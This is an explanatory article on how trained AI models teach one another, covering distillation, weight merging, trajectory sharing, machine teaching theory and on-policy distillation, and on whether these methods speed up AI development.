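# Machine teaching and knowledge transfer between trained AI agents, and whether it speeds up AI development

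## What it means for one AI system to teach another

Knowledge transfer between AI systems means using one trained system, the teacher, to train or guide another, the student. Developers use knowledge transfer to make small, cheap models behave like large, expensive ones, and increasingly to combine the skills of several specialist models in one. A student can later become a teacher, which raises the question of whether each model can make the next one better or quicker to build. People who argue about this often mean different things by "quicker", so the terms need defining first.

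### What a trained model is

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has many billions of weights. These are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from random values, runs examples through the network and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. When training stops, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and the code to run it has the model.

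A language model's weights define a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Researchers call this rule a policy. They also use the term for the rule a system follows to choose actions, such as moving a chess piece or running a command.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a sequence of stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives it broad knowledge but doesn't prepare it for a particular job. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the training algorithm makes high-scoring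 ones more probable. The scores may come from human ratings or from a verifier, which is a test, program or model that judges whether an output is correct. Most of the teaching in the following sections happens in post-training, to which the report attributes a growing share of recent capability gains.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use "agent" only for a model that runs in a loop, not one that answers once. The model observes its surroundings, acts through tools, looks at the result, and repeats this until some condition stops it. A trajectory is the record of one such run, including everything the agent saw and did and how the run ended.

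Developers can also give a model knowledge without training it, by putting text in its prompt, the input it reads before it answers. This leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting the text removes the knowledge. Text in a prompt is easy to read, correct and withdraw, while knowledge in weights is hard to update selectively, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. But a prompt has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and the model has to process it again every time. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) describe a case where storing knowledge in weights worked better. They trained a student on about 8,000 trajectories from one large codebase, for roughly $1,300, and on that codebase it matched the stronger model that had produced the trajectories. They attribute this to the student carrying the codebase in its weights,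 while the teacher had to read it through its context window.

### Five ways to pass on one skill

Suppose an agent has learned through trial and error to repair one type of bug, in which a program puts two times from different time zones in the wrong order. The agent finds the line where the program drops the time zone, writes a small test that reproduces the failure, and fixes the fault at its source. If a second agent cannot do this, its developers have five options.

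| Channel | What the student gets | What it must share with the teacher | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or averaging weights | The numbers themselves | Architecture; for averaging, also a common pretrained ancestor | Yes, without training |
| Imitating outputs | The teacher's answers, or its probabilities for each token | Little for answers; normally the same token list for probabilities | Yes |
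| Sharing trajectories | Records of whole repair attempts | Similar tools and command formats | Usually |
| Sharing written lessons | Advice in plain language | Ability to read and apply it; a similar working environment | No |
| Inventing practice tasks | Broken programs with tests | A runnable environment; a suitable level of skill | Yes, through its own practice |

Copying the file is perfect transfer, and also replacement: the second agent becomes the first and loses whatever it could do before. Averaging tries to keep both. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists of weights, the merged model is

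θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂

with both λ equal to one half in the simplest case. It is odd that this works at all. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), models that developers fine-tuned from the same pretrained start tend to lie in one region of low error, so a point on the straight line between them is usually a decent model too. Between models from independent random starts the line runs through regions of high error, and the average is likely to be useless. Merging methods therefore overwhelmingly assume the same starting weights, architecture and internal layout, and often the same token list, as *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes. Even among siblings an equal average can weaken one skill more than another, which is why *ACLArena* (2026) also tries larger coefficients for the capabilities that come out weakest.

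The second option, imitation of outputs, is distillation. The teacher answers thousands of bug reports and the developers train the student to produce the same answers. The student can come from a different family and have a different size, since all it needs is text: Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained small Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its R1 model. With access to the teacher's internals, developers can instead match its whole probability distribution at each token, which is a richer signal. (The loss functions come in the section on training a student on a teacher's outputs.)

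It also matters whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its own. Ordinary distillation is off-policy, meaning that the student learns from another system's attempts. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to watching a chess grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice will rarely reach. In on-policy learning, the student makes its own attempts, and in on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token of them. The teacher need not be larger than the student. Hugging Face reports that several developers now train separate specialists from one base model, in areas such as mathematics and code, and then use them all to grade a single student of the same size.

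Trajectories include the environment's responses and the final result, which answers alone lack, so developers can discard the failures. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had teacher models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, make 17,906 attempts at repairing synthetic bugs. The repaired code passed its tests in 36% of the attempts. After limiting repeats of the same task, they trained a student from Alibaba's Qwen family on 5,016 successful trajectories. The student's score rose from about 7% to 40% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that people have checked for fairness. Claude scored 58% with the same tools. Sharing tools matters because a record full of commands to one file editor is of little use to an agent that has a different one.

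Developers can also paste a trajectory into the student's prompt without changing its weights, but this does not work very well. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent material from other types of coding task and tested it on six benchmarks. Raw trajectories raised its average score from 52.3% to 53.4%, while short general lessons that a model extracted from the same runs raised it to 56.0%. In one case the agent followed an old trajectory so literally that it repeated a command its software no longer accepted.

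Those short lessons are the fourth channel. For the time-zone bug, one might read, "Before you change a comparison of two times, find where the zone is lost and write a test that fails." Almost any competent language model can use such a sentence, whatever its architecture. Still, a model seems to benefit most from lessons it wrote itself. On three of the benchmarks, with a single attempt per task, Kim and colleagues measured 51.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini without lessons, 51.8% and 52.8% with lessons from two other models, and 54.3% with its own. The 0.3-point gain is too small to rely on. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), instructions drawn from a smaller model's trajectories raised a larger model's score on a table-reading benchmark by as much as 57.65 percentage points, though that gain was not typical. When the student is the weaker model, the text may need rewriting. *Skill Transfer* (2026) does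 this by comparing the strong agent's trajectories with the weak one's and editing the instructions where they diverge.

In the last channel, the student never sees a solution. The teacher takes a working program, breaks part of it, such as its time-zone handling, and gives the student the broken code with a failing test. The student must find its own repair, and reinforcement learning makes repairs that pass the test more likely. These tasks are cheap to make. Yang and colleagues made about 50,000 for $1,360. The tasks have to be hard enough to teach something and easy enough that the student sometimes succeeds. One way to ensure this is to train the task-maker as well. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both create and repair bugs, and rewarded it most for creating bugs that it managed to repair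 only on rare attempts. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher with frozen weights that attempts every task the student gets.

In practice, researchers combine these channels freely. Yang and colleagues used two of them, first invented tasks and then trajectories of a teacher solving those tasks.

### Three things that "faster" can mean

The most visible effect of all this is on the cost of reproducing a known capability. Shen and colleagues calculate that their method reaches a given level of bug-fixing at one fifty-seventh of the cost of the SWE-smith method, less than a year after it appeared. Across many models, the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed benchmark level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Commenters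 disputed the size of that range; the later section on measurements takes up the dispute. The post calls this quantity "catch-up" and keeps it apart from progress at the frontier, partly because distillation favours the follower: once one model has a capability, its outputs become training data for others. (The price of running a finished model is another matter again, and the subject of *The Price of Progress* (2025).)

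The second quantity is the development cycle, the time one developer takes between model generations. The third is the frontier pace, the rate at which the best capability available anywhere improves.

Training on another model's outputs can make an existing capability much cheaper to reach without speeding up progress at the frontier. In an invented example, a company called Leader has the best model in the world, which scores 100 on some scale of ability, up from 90 the year before. A rival called Follower would have to spend $200 million to build a model that scores 100 from scratch. A year later, Leader has reached 110, and Follower has bought access to Leader's old model, trained on its outputs, and reached 100 for $20 million. The cost of reaching 100 has fallen tenfold, but the best score in the world has risen by 10 points, the same as the year before.

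If Leader releases a new model every six months instead of every twelve, and each is 5 points better than the last, its development cycle has halved but the frontier still moves at 10 points a year.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) puts the relation between the last two quantities in a formula. If one trip round an improvement loop takes time T and raises capability from A₁ to A₂, the doubling time is

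D = T / log₂(A₂/A₁)

A loop that doubles capability every month improves it at the same rate as one that quadruples it every two months. A shorter loop therefore speeds up frontier progress only if the gain per loop does not shrink in proportion.

Cheaper reproduction can also advance the frontier, but indirectly. Leader might use distillation to build its own research assistants at a tenth of the cost, spend the savings on experiments, and reach 113 instead of 110. Whether companies in Leader's position gain much this way is an empirical question. There seems to be little room to advance the frontier directly by training students that surpass their teachers. Shen and colleagues write that a student's performance is "largely bounded" by its teacher's, with modest exceptions, and that where no stronger teacher exists, further progress may require reinforcement learning.

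### Savings that repeat and savings that do not

Follower's tenfold saving happens once. It makes one model cheaper but doesn't make the next improvement any easier. A gain is self-amplifying if it makes the next improvement at least as large or as fast.

Suppose the time-zone agent repairs 40% of such bugs and trains a student that repairs 50%. That student trains one that repairs 55%, which trains one that repairs 57.5%. Each student outperforms its teacher, so this is a real feedback loop, but if the gains keep halving, the repair rate will never pass 60%. Forethought uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that help to build more capable successors, which is broad enough to include loops that level off like this one. Observing such a loop is therefore not evidence of amplification.

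*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) proposes a test based on r, the number of times a technology's output doubles when the total effort ever put into it doubles. If the output is reinvested as new effort, an r of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, which already meets the definition of self-amplifying. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The paper illustrates the accelerating case with human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million and about 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

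Whether gains appear to grow or shrink can depend on the scale used to measure them. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, gains must eventually shrink, however well the loop works. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly a straight line in Elo ratings and an exponential curve in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who claims that gains are growing therefore needs to justify their choice of units.

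It also needs several generations in a row, with people, chips and human-written data held steady, because if computing power doubles each round, the gains may come from that. A claim about the frontier needs the best existing system as its baseline. The SWE-smith student rose from 7% to 40% in a single round, but it remained below its main teacher, which stayed at 58%.

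## The mathematics of choosing what to teach

SWE-smith trained its student model on 5,016 successful trajectories. A smaller, better-chosen set might have worked as well. Nobody knows how small that set could be for a large language model, but a branch of theory called machine teaching gives the exact minimum size for much simpler students.

Machine learning starts from a training set and looks for a model. Machine teaching starts from the model that the student should end up with and looks for the best training set. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the teacher's task as a minimisation over training sets D:

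minimise ‖A(D) − θ*‖² + η|D|

Here θ* is the list of target weights, A is the student's learning algorithm, and A(D) is the list of weights it produces from D. The first term measures how far the student ends up from the target. The second adds a penalty of η for each of the |D| examples. Finding A(D) means training the student, which is itself an optimisation, so the problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. The teacher can be a person, a program or an attacker. Someone who feeds a spam filter misleading emails to shift its threshold is solving the same problem.

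### Teaching dimension

If the student must learn the target exactly, the teacher can minimise only the number of examples. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest training set from which the student's algorithm learns the target model and no other.

The standard example is a rule that labels numbers between 0 and 1 "no" if they are below some cut-off and "yes" otherwise. The student has to locate the cut-off to within an error of ε = 0.001.

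Suppose a learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers below it are labelled "no" and numbers above it "yes". A passive learner receives random numbers with their correct labels. After n examples, neighbouring numbers are about 1/n apart, and the cut-off could be anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Shrinking that gap to 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 examples. An active learner chooses which numbers to ask about, and its best strategy is to pick the midpoint of the range still in doubt, since each answer rules out half. After n questions the range is 2⁻ⁿ wide, so about ten questions narrow it to 0.001. A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 0.62 can show just two numbers, 0.6196 labelled "no" and 0.6204 labelled "yes". For an error of one in a million, the passive learner needs about a million examples and the active learner 20 questions, but the taught learner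 still needs only two examples.

This result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the count ignores how precise the two examples are. Picking out one of 1,000 possible cut-offs takes about ten bits of information. The active learner gets them from ten yes-or-no answers, and the taught learner gets them from the decimal places of the two examples. Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to a code, with the student's learning algorithm as the decoder. A teacher and student who share a numbered list of all possible rules could cheat by letting the 17th item mean "rule 17". Theorists try to exclude such collusion, but had no generally accepted definition of it when the overview appeared.

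The same data can teach different things to students with different learning algorithms. Ridge regression, for example, fits a line but adds a penalty of strength λ that pulls the slope towards zero. If the line has to pass through the origin, a student given one example at x = 1 with value y learns a slope of y/(1 + λ). Suppose the target slope is 2 and λ is 1. The true line passes through the point (1, 2), but a student given that point learns a slope of only 1. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher has to give the false value y = 4. A student with no penalty would learn a slope of 4 from the same example.

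Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, derived the first known values for ridge regression and two methods that sort inputs into classes. A support vector machine separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and logistic regression estimates the probability of each class. For models without a constant term, the results are:

| Student | Examples to teach the exact weights | Examples to teach only the boundary between classes |
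|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | Does not apply |
| Support vector machine | λ‖θ*‖², rounded up | 1 |
| Logistic regression | About λ‖θ*‖²/0.28, rounded up | 1 |

When λ‖θ*‖² is 5, where θ* is the target weights and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, teaching the target takes one example for ridge regression, five for a support vector machine and 18 for logistic regression. The numbers differ because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, the examples must balance that pull at the target, and the three methods differ in how hard a single example can pull. In ridge regression, an example's pull grows without limit as its y value becomes more extreme, so one example with an extreme enough value is sufficient. In a support vector machine, each example contributes at most 1 towards a required total of λ‖θ*‖², so a total of 5 takes at least five examples.

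An older type of student in the theory keeps every rule that fits the data. When the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous range, no finite set of examples narrows these rules down to one, so Liu and Zhu give this student's teaching dimension as infinite. A support vector machine chooses the cut-off midway between the two nearest examples with opposite labels, so two examples are enough to teach it the exact cut-off.

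### Students that learn in steps, in secret or in groups

These results assume a student that takes in the whole training set at once and solves its problem exactly. Neural networks learn in small steps, so a teacher can check the student's progress before choosing the next example. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, analyse this case. If w is the student's current list of weights and η is now the size of its learning step, one example changes the squared distance to the target by

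η²T₁ − 2ηT₂

T₁ is the squared size of the correction that the example causes, which they treat as its difficulty. T₂ measures how well that correction lines up with the direction from w to the target, which is its usefulness. The teacher picks the example that makes the whole expression as negative as possible. Early in training the corrections are large, T₁ dominates and easy examples win. Later the corrections shrink and harder examples become worthwhile. (Some of the task generators in a later section also adjust difficulty to the student.)

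If the loss is well-behaved and the teacher can invent examples, the number of examples needed to bring the student within ε of the target weights grows only as log(1/ε). If each example halved the remaining distance, ten would reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. The student needs more than two examples because it learns in steps, and one example usually can't take it all the way to the target. Order also mattered in experiments by Liu and colleagues, where students learned faster from the teacher's sequence than from the same examples in random order. For neural networks that recognise images, the researchers taught only the final layer and took the target weights from a network they had already trained.

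A teacher that can't see inside the student may need far more data. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues describe a student that looks at just one of k measurements and ignores the rest. If the teacher knows which one, two examples are enough. If it doesn't, and can't ask, it may have to show all 2k examples in their construction. Quizzing the student between lessons helps a great deal. The number of examples then grows at most as

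t · log|X| · log|H|

where t is the size of the best possible set, |X| is the number of available examples and |H| is the number of rules the student could learn. The price is that the teacher must quiz the student on practically everything in X.

This method also shrank existing datasets, stopping when accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy from training on the full dataset. It kept 19 of 4,000 points in one artificial dataset and a much larger share, 4,445 of 60,000, in a dataset of handwritten digit images. Reductions for other real data are probably closer to the result for the digits.

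Several students may also have to share one training set. Two ridge-regression students with different penalties can never both learn the same non-zero slope exactly, because any data that gives one the right slope gives the other a different one. Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, therefore ask how many examples it takes to bring every student close enough. In one of their cases, the students estimate an average, starting from different guesses. The number of examples needed depends on how far apart the guesses are, not on the number of students. Suppose the guesses span a range of 10, each student must end within 0.1 of the truth, and a single example weighs as much with a student as its initial guess. Their formula gives 49 examples, whether there are a hundred students or a million. If the range is 20, it gives 99. With the range of 10, splitting the students into 25 groups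 with similar guesses reduces the total to 25 examples, one per group. Teaching a million students individually would take a million examples.

### The cost of discovery and the cost of transfer

In all of these cases, the teacher starts with the answer, or at least with the correct label for every example. Zhu and colleagues say that teaching a model that already exists is useful because there is often no direct way to transfer it to the learner. For example, a geologist who can tell rock types apart has to teach students with samples. AI developers can sometimes copy the model's weights instead, within the limits already described.

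Either way, teaching removes the student's search and leaves the original search as expensive as before. Call the cost of discovery F and the cost of transfer T. If N learners each search for themselves, the total is N × F. If one searches and teaches the others, it is

F + (N − 1) × T

With 100 passive learners in the threshold example, F is about 1,000 examples and T is 2, so the total falls from 100,000 to 1,198. The first learner's search uses almost all of the remaining examples, and better teaching can't reduce that number. Follower's tenfold saving in the previous section came from a lower T, after Leader had already done the learning that F counts.

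T also includes the work of designing the lesson, which a count of examples leaves out. Even some simple teaching problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Choosing training data for language models

The theory's assumptions mostly fail for large neural networks. There is no single θ*, since many settings of the weights produce identical behaviour. The loss is not convex in the weights (it has many valleys instead of one), so the result depends on where training starts and on the order of the data. Xue (2023), in *Establishing a Unified Framework for Iterative Machine Teaching*, found that teachers that were themselves trained models needed delicate tuning and depended strongly on the student's starting weights. Calculating A(D) exactly requires training the student from start to finish, which a developer of large models can't do for thousands of candidate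 datasets.

Most researchers who select data for language models therefore drop θ* and aim for a measured result. *BLISS* (2025) states the usual version of the problem, which is to choose the subset of training data that gives the lowest error on separate validation data. The validation data stands in for tasks that nobody can see in advance. A developer with a good measure of performance and a large pool of text doesn't need a finished model to copy, so better selection could also make it easier to discover something new.

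The published tests use small or old models, so it is hard to tell how much selecting training data could save. The exact effect of each example on validation error depends on a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, that is more than 10¹⁸ entries. *BLADE* (2026) avoids the matrix by using two copies of the model. The first trains only on the selected tokens. The second regularly restarts from the first copy's weights and trains on the validation data as well. *BLADE* selects the tokens that the second copy predicts much better than the first.

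TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, averaged 29.7% on nine tests after training on 3 billion tokens selected using mathematics problems as validation data. It averaged 16.7% after training on the full 5 billion tokens. But selection took extra computation, and the run lasted 494 minutes instead of 315. The run on all 5 billion tokens also had no access to the validation problems, so some of the gain may come from them. With a broader goal, the advantage of selection was small, 51.7% against 49.9%.

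*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original theory and extends it to the attention mechanism that language models use. Its rule is to train on the examples where the student's output is furthest from the correct answer. This cut fine-tuning time for three 7-billion-weight language models by about 13%, mostly with slightly better scores. In a test on image models, always choosing the hardest examples gave worse results than ordinary training on two of three tasks. A version that only made hard examples more likely to be chosen matched or beat ordinary training on all three and took 21% less time. These savings are useful but much smaller than the reduction from 1,000 examples to two.

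Training text can be written to change particular weights in a language model, but this can take millions of texts. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) calculates, for models of up to 2 billion weights, how the outcome of a whole training run would change if one example counted slightly more. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used such calculations to reward a model for writing useful training text. In one demonstration, the model paraphrased Wikipedia articles so that training the small model GPT-2 on the paraphrases would draw a QR code in GPT-2's weights. The resulting code covered 441 weights and could be scanned. The writing model went through 200 rounds of 98,304 texts, nearly 20 million in all.

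In a smaller version, the method worked when Thrush and colleagues simulated a student that used Adam, a common rule for turning errors into weight updates, but failed when the student used plain gradient descent, a simpler rule. The decoder therefore matters here as much as it does in ridge regression. Distillation avoids this search for ideal examples by using large numbers of ordinary ones.

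## Training a student model on a teacher's outputs

Suppose a teacher model is writing advice about the time-zone bug and has got as far as "convert both times to". It gives "UTC" a 70% chance of being the next word, "local" 20% and "text" 10%. The student, reading the same half-sentence, gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to bring its numbers closer to the teacher's, here and at millions of other points in other texts. (Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.)

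### The gap at a single word

A student model that learns from a textbook gets only the word printed there, such as "UTC". This is a hard target, which gives "UTC" a probability of 1 and every other word 0. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who gave distillation its name in 2015, instead used the teacher's full list of probabilities, which they called soft targets. A training step moves each word's score in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. If the student gives "UTC" 0.5, "local" 0.4 and "text" 0.1, the hard target pushes "UTC" up by 0.5, "local" down by 0.4 and "text" down by 0.1. If the teacher gives the same words 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the soft target pushes "UTC" up by 0.2 and "local" down by 0.2, and leaves "text" unchanged because the student's probability already matches the teacher's.

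The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Forward divergence weights each word by the teacher's probability:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.097

Reverse divergence weights each word by the student's probability and turns the fractions over:

0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.109

Both results are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and both would be zero if the models agreed.

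The forward and reverse divergences are close here, but they can rank two students differently. Suppose a teacher assigns a probability of 49% to each of two good words and 2% to a bad word. Student A nearly always uses the same good word (96%, 2%, 2%), while student B spreads its choices and often uses the bad word (30%, 30%, 40%). The forward divergence is 1.24 for A and 0.42 for B, because A rarely uses a word that the teacher uses half the time. The reverse divergence is 0.58 for A and 0.90 for B, because B often uses a word that the teacher rarely uses. A small student can't match a large teacher everywhere, so its developers have to choose which kind of mismatch to accept. For code or mathematics, A is clearly the more useful model.

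Developers who can see the teacher's text but not its probabilities can still reduce the forward divergence. If the teacher completes the sentence 1,000 times, about 700 completions will contain "UTC", 200 "local" and 100 "text". Training on all of them pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as the soft targets would, though each completion gives a noisier signal. The SWE-smith student learned this way, and a company can learn from a rival's model in the same way, which a later section covers.

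When a student trained on a teacher's text later works alone, an early mistake can lead it into situations that the text never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Even if one mistake did not make the next more likely, a student that makes a mistake at 1% of steps would get through a 200-step repair without one only 13% of the time. Thinking Machines points to earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

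### Scoring the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the teacher reads the student's own attempt in a single pass, which takes much less computation than writing one, and assigns its own probability to every token. Each token's score is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In the opening example, "UTC" scores +0.34, "local" −0.69 and "text" 0. The average over the student's own choices is −0.109, which is the reverse divergence with its sign changed. Raising the scores therefore reduces the reverse divergence.

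Thinking Machines illustrates these scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The words that began each wrong turn in its reasoning got the worst scores. The wrong final answer got no penalty because the teacher also rated it likely, given the reasoning before it. So the scores measure agreement with the teacher at each step, and they would reward the student for copying the teacher's mistaken habits.

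These scores carry far more information than the single reward at the end of an attempt in ordinary reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail result provides an average of one bit if the student passes half the time, which is the maximum, and about 0.08 bits if it passes once in a hundred attempts. It also doesn't show which step of a failed attempt was wrong. A teacher gives 1,000 scores for an attempt of 1,000 tokens. Thinking Machines describes the difference as O(1) bits per attempt against O(N), where N is the number of tokens, so the information from a teacher grows with the length of the attempt. The teacher probably doesn't provide 1,000 times as much information, since neighbouring scores overlap. The student can also learn from unfinished attempts, because it gets feedback before reaching an answer.

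It is less clear how much it helps for the student to write the attempts itself. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the attempts and the direction of the divergence separately, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The source made little difference with forward divergence, but reverse divergence worked better on the student's own attempts. Students trained on their own attempts also did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, though this advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning.

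### What distillation saves, and who paid for the teacher

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the best-known comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Alibaba first trained a model with 8 billion weights on text generated by larger Qwen models. It then trained one copy further with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, both on mathematics and code.

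| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not given |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions. Distillation produced higher scores on all three with a tenth of the GPU hours.

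The report also gives the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning left this figure unchanged, at 90.0% for 2024 and 83.3% for 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that learning from a teacher can widen the range of problems a student can solve, while reinforcement learning only makes the student more reliable within that range. That may be right, but each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the evidence is one extra problem solved in each year.

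The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which was either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. These larger models went through four stages of post-training, two of which used reinforcement learning. Leaving out that training is reasonable for Alibaba, which wanted the large models anyway and used them to teach six smaller ones. A developer with no teacher would have to train one first, so its total would be much higher.

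Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in a simpler form. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 problems with answers from another model, which brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on about 77,000 further problems, then raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that the student would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70% on teacher-written text alone. Compared with that, on-policy distillation used about one-ninth of the computation if the teacher's text already exists, and about one-thirtieth if it has to be generated. Measured in GPU hours, the first figure is closer to one-eighteenth, because processing the student's attempts is easy to spread over many chips. These figures include the computation for running the teacher but not for training it. They also depend on the 2-million-problem estimate, which was extrapolated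 and not tested by training a model.

A second experiment by the company does show how much computation the teacher's training took. The company applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B-Base for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, and because it also used shorter attempts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation overall. If the reinforcement learning took 100 units of computation (F in the notation of the previous section), teaching the copy took one or two (T). Producing ten models, including the teacher, would take between 109 and 118 units instead of 1,000, but a developer who wants only one model saves nothing. Thinking Machines suggests that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy.

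### Combining specialists in one model

Distillation can also help a developer that has no larger model to use as a teacher. Companies want one model that is good at mathematics, programming, following instructions and much else, and each of these needs its own kind of reinforcement learning. Training on all of them at once tends to produce a model slightly worse at each than a specialist, while training on them one after another can erode the earlier skills.

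The method mentioned earlier, in which several specialists grade one student, is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used at the Chinese company Xiaomi. Developers make a copy of one general model for each domain, turn each copy into a specialist with reinforcement learning and freeze its weights. They then give the general model problems from every domain, and the matching specialist scores each attempt.

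Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining three specialist models trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They averaged the results over mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, on a scale where 0 is the general model's performance and 1 is the specialists' performance.

| Method | Share of the specialists' gains | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| General model, before | 0 | 35.8% |
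| Specialists | 1 | 51.2% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 0.78 | 47.8% |
| Training on the specialists' text | 0.82 | 45.8% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.86 | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, all domains mixed | 0.88 | 48.8% |
| MOPD | 0.94 | 50.4% |

MOPD came first overall, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning was modest, and mixed training scored higher on two of the five benchmarks. Plain averaging of the specialists' weights did badly even though the specialists descended from the same model, which supports the earlier warning that an equal average can weaken some skills.

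In the combining stage, MOPD needed only about 25,000 attempts to reach the specialist's level in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But each specialist had already used 150,000 to 175,000 attempts, so the whole procedure doesn't take fewer attempts. It could still shorten a development cycle, because teams can train their specialists in parallel, with different settings, and if one run fails the others carry on. With mixed training, a failure means restarting every domain. Ma and colleagues argue that MOPD raises a team's output if there is enough computing power, but they give no figures for the time saved.

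Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights, which matched or passed its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. *MOPD-Router* (2026) names four other models whose developers adopted it: GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same process of training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then training a single student using reverse divergence. Most of these models come from Chinese companies that publish their methods. It is harder to say how widely the leading American laboratories use MOPD.

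### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a stronger model from elsewhere, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student then scored 51.6% on AIME 2026, below both the 65.3% it reached with its own specialist and the 54.5% it scored before any distillation. A variant that compared the 64 most likely tokens at each point, instead of only the one the student wrote, scored 0.4%.

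*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that for distillation to succeed, the teacher and student need compatible thinking patterns, and the teacher has to offer something the student has not already learned.

The measure of compatibility is the overlap between the tokens to which each model assigns the highest probability at the same point in the student's attempt. In one test, two teachers with 4 billion weights each had broadly similar scores. One was a base model trained further with reinforcement learning, and the other was a finished chat model. The student, also a base model, overlapped more with the first teacher and learned more from it. In successful runs the overlap typically rose during training, in one case from 72% to over 91%, while in failing runs it stayed flat.

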